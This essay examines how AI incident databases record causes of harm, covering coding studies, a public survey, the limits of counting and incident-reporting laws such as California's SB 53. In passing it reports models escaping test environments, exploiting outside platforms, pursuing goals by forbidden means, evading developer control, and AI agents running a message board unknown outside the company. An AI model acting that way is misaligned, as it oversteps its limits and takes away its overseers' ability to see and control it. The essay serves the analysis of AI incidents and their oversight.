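Reporting affects the recorded causes as well as the recorded harms. A journalist can find out what a user typed and see the resulting picture, but information about the training data and skipped tests is held inside the company. In May 2026, only people at OpenAI knew about its agents' message board, so no database could have listed it. Regulatory cases probably skew the totals toward rule-breaking by companies, because a regulator that acts against a company is alleging that it broke a rule. In 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission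 acted against Amazon for keeping children's Alexa recordings after parents had asked it to delete them. The researchers did not record whether they learned of each incident through a newspaper, a court or a regulator, so the size of these effects is unknown.

For 112 of the incidents, the reports gave too little detail for the researchers to tell what kind of harm an individual child had suffered. They still assigned a cause to all 112, although a cause is generally harder to establish than a harm.

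The counts also don't measure how often AI use leads to harm. The databases may group related events or list them separately, so incidents involving Grok's image editor could be counted as one or as dozens. Recorded incidents rose sharply after 2022, but so did the number of people using AI and the number of reporters covering it.

### What changes when coders can name several causes

The 2025 study by Li and colleagues avoids two of these problems. They used only the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, leaving out the OECD's monitor because software selects its entries and its definition of an incident is broader. They also recorded every cause that applied to each incident. The study covered 499 incidents that involved generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video) and affected people of any age.

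Causes related to use contributed to 301 incidents, 198 of which involved malicious use, often with deepfakes. Development and evaluation contributed to 118 incidents, design to 112, and the way a company released its system to 9. Most of the harm fell on people who were not using the system, as it did with Grok.

Both studies therefore attribute most incidents to something other than a malfunctioning model, but they differ on how often malicious use is to blame. It accounts for 40 percent of incidents in the 2025 study and is the primary cause of only 17 percent in the study of children. The studies cover different ages, technologies and sources, any of which could explain the gap. The study of children drew 86 percent of its incidents from the OECD's monitor. Its dataset is public, so someone could check whether the other 14 percent show a different pattern.

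Coders could assign several causes to an incident, but apparently they rarely chose causes from more than one of the four groups. The four totals add up to 540, only 41 more than the number of incidents. If every incident received at least one cause, then at most 41 of them, or 8 percent, had causes in more than one group. This share is probably low because press reports tend to describe one thing going wrong and the coders were looking for the issue closest to the harm, not because the other 92 percent of incidents were so simple.

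Li and colleagues made an exception for incidents in which lawyers submitted invented court cases to judges. They recorded both the model's hallucination and the lawyer's failure to check it, because the harm required both. A study limited to one primary cause would omit this interaction, which is the most useful fact about the incident.

The guardrails category covers safety features that failed or caused a new problem, and the coders applied it to just 13 incidents. It excludes tools that never had safeguards, so the most careless developers may not appear in it at all. The coders also found only six incidents in which a developer had failed to anticipate a plausible use. This is much more likely to be because news reports rarely reveal what a developer foresaw than because developers foresee nearly everything.

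Li and colleagues also had to fill gaps in the reports by imagining the worst case. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded someone to have their dog put down. Nobody knew whether the advice was wrong, so the coders assumed it was.

An earlier analysis found nearly the opposite. Velázquez and colleagues (2024) used language models to classify 639 incidents involving AI of all kinds, and found that most harms were not malicious and fell on the person using the system. Li and colleagues attribute the contrast to generative AI, which makes impersonation and fake images easy. That is plausible, but the two teams also used different methods to classify incidents.

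### Which failures the public notices

People can report only the failures they notice. In August 2025, Li and colleagues surveyed 960 Americans, giving each a scenario involving a fictional chatbot. About half read only what someone was using the chatbot for, such as finding a recipe for a friend with a nut allergy, and then wrote down what might go wrong. Poor-quality output came up in 27.8 percent of their answers and hallucination in 26.7 percent. Few people mentioned malicious use or how developers collect data, although both are common in the databases.

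The other participants read about a specific failure and rated how likely it was. They tended to find failures of use the most likely, and everyone who read about students getting a chatbot to write their essays thought it very likely. So people readily believe misuse is likely once someone describes it, even if they don't think of it first.

When asked who should address the potential harms of generative AI, 48.9 percent of respondents named regulators or government, 46.7 percent named AI companies, and only 11.6 percent named users. (Respondents could name more than one, and 29.5 percent called for a shared effort.) This is close to the approach of Florida's product-liability law.

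The participants came from a paid online panel, and 93 percent of them used generative AI, so the percentages don't represent the American public. Most scenarios also asked them to imagine being the user, which probably made them less likely to see users as a danger.

### Why counting misses disasters and new failures

An incident database gives each incident one entry, however much harm it did. Suppose that minor failures harm 1,000 people a year, one at a time, and that every year there is also a 5 percent chance of a disaster that harms 100,000. On average, disasters would harm 5,000 people a year, five times as many as the minor failures. But a database covering five years would have a 77 percent chance of containing no disaster. If it did contain one, the disaster would be one entry among about 5,000 and would barely be visible in a chart of incidents by cause.

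These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for AI. In the debate about misalignment, a low count of model failures is therefore weak evidence that dangerous models are not a serious problem, and no evidence that they are.

Counts are even less useful for new kinds of failure, because the categories are based on earlier failures. None of the fourteen causes in the 2025 study describes a model that pursues its goal competently by forbidden means, so someone classifying the attack on Hugging Face would have had no obvious category for it. Eighteen months after that study, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) referred to dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited flaws on outside platforms.

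### Mandatory reports and full investigations

*Safe by Benchmark* calls for compulsory reporting of incidents involving children, with standard details such as the child's age band, the setting and whether the child was using the system. The paper reports that no mandatory channel for such incidents exists. Compulsory reports would bring in incidents that never reach a newspaper. To help identify causes, they would also need to include what safeguards were running, what the company already knew and who could have stopped the system.

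The researchers suggest building on the EU's AI Act, which they say already requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. But this duty probably has little practical effect yet, because the main deadline for many of these systems has moved to 2 December 2027 (Mills, 2026, *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*). Raposo (2026) complains in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the EU has only given itself more time.

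American states have moved faster, but on a different class of incident. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws with incident-reporting provisions for the most advanced models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). California's SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. The office must review these reports and may also review reports from the public, under the statute as reproduced by Counsel Stack.

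SB 53 addresses catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* gives the threshold as fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. An analysis for the California Assembly lists models that evade their developer's control as one source of such risk, and some thefts of model weights as reportable incidents. The law would probably not have covered the Kenwood detector or most incidents in the databases, but it could help with the severe and unfamiliar failures that the databases miss.

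Outside researchers will learn little directly from the reports, because they are exempt from public-records requests and the office publishes only an anonymised yearly summary. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but it also prevents anyone else from checking how the office has classified a cause. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says California still has to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government. In November 2026 the state's advisers recommended expanding incident reporting, but the expansion is not yet law.

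A company's report will also tend to give the company's view. xAI would presumably have reported its image editor's output as misuse, and the gaps in its risk assessment came out only because Canada's privacy commissioner investigated. Investigators with the power to demand records can find such facts, but coders working from news stories can't.

Fully investigating every incident would be too expensive, but a regulator that received compulsory reports could investigate a random sample. A hundred investigations would be enough to estimate, to within about ten percentage points, how often a better model, or a specific change in the product or organisation, would have prevented the harm. No such study of AI incidents appears to exist.
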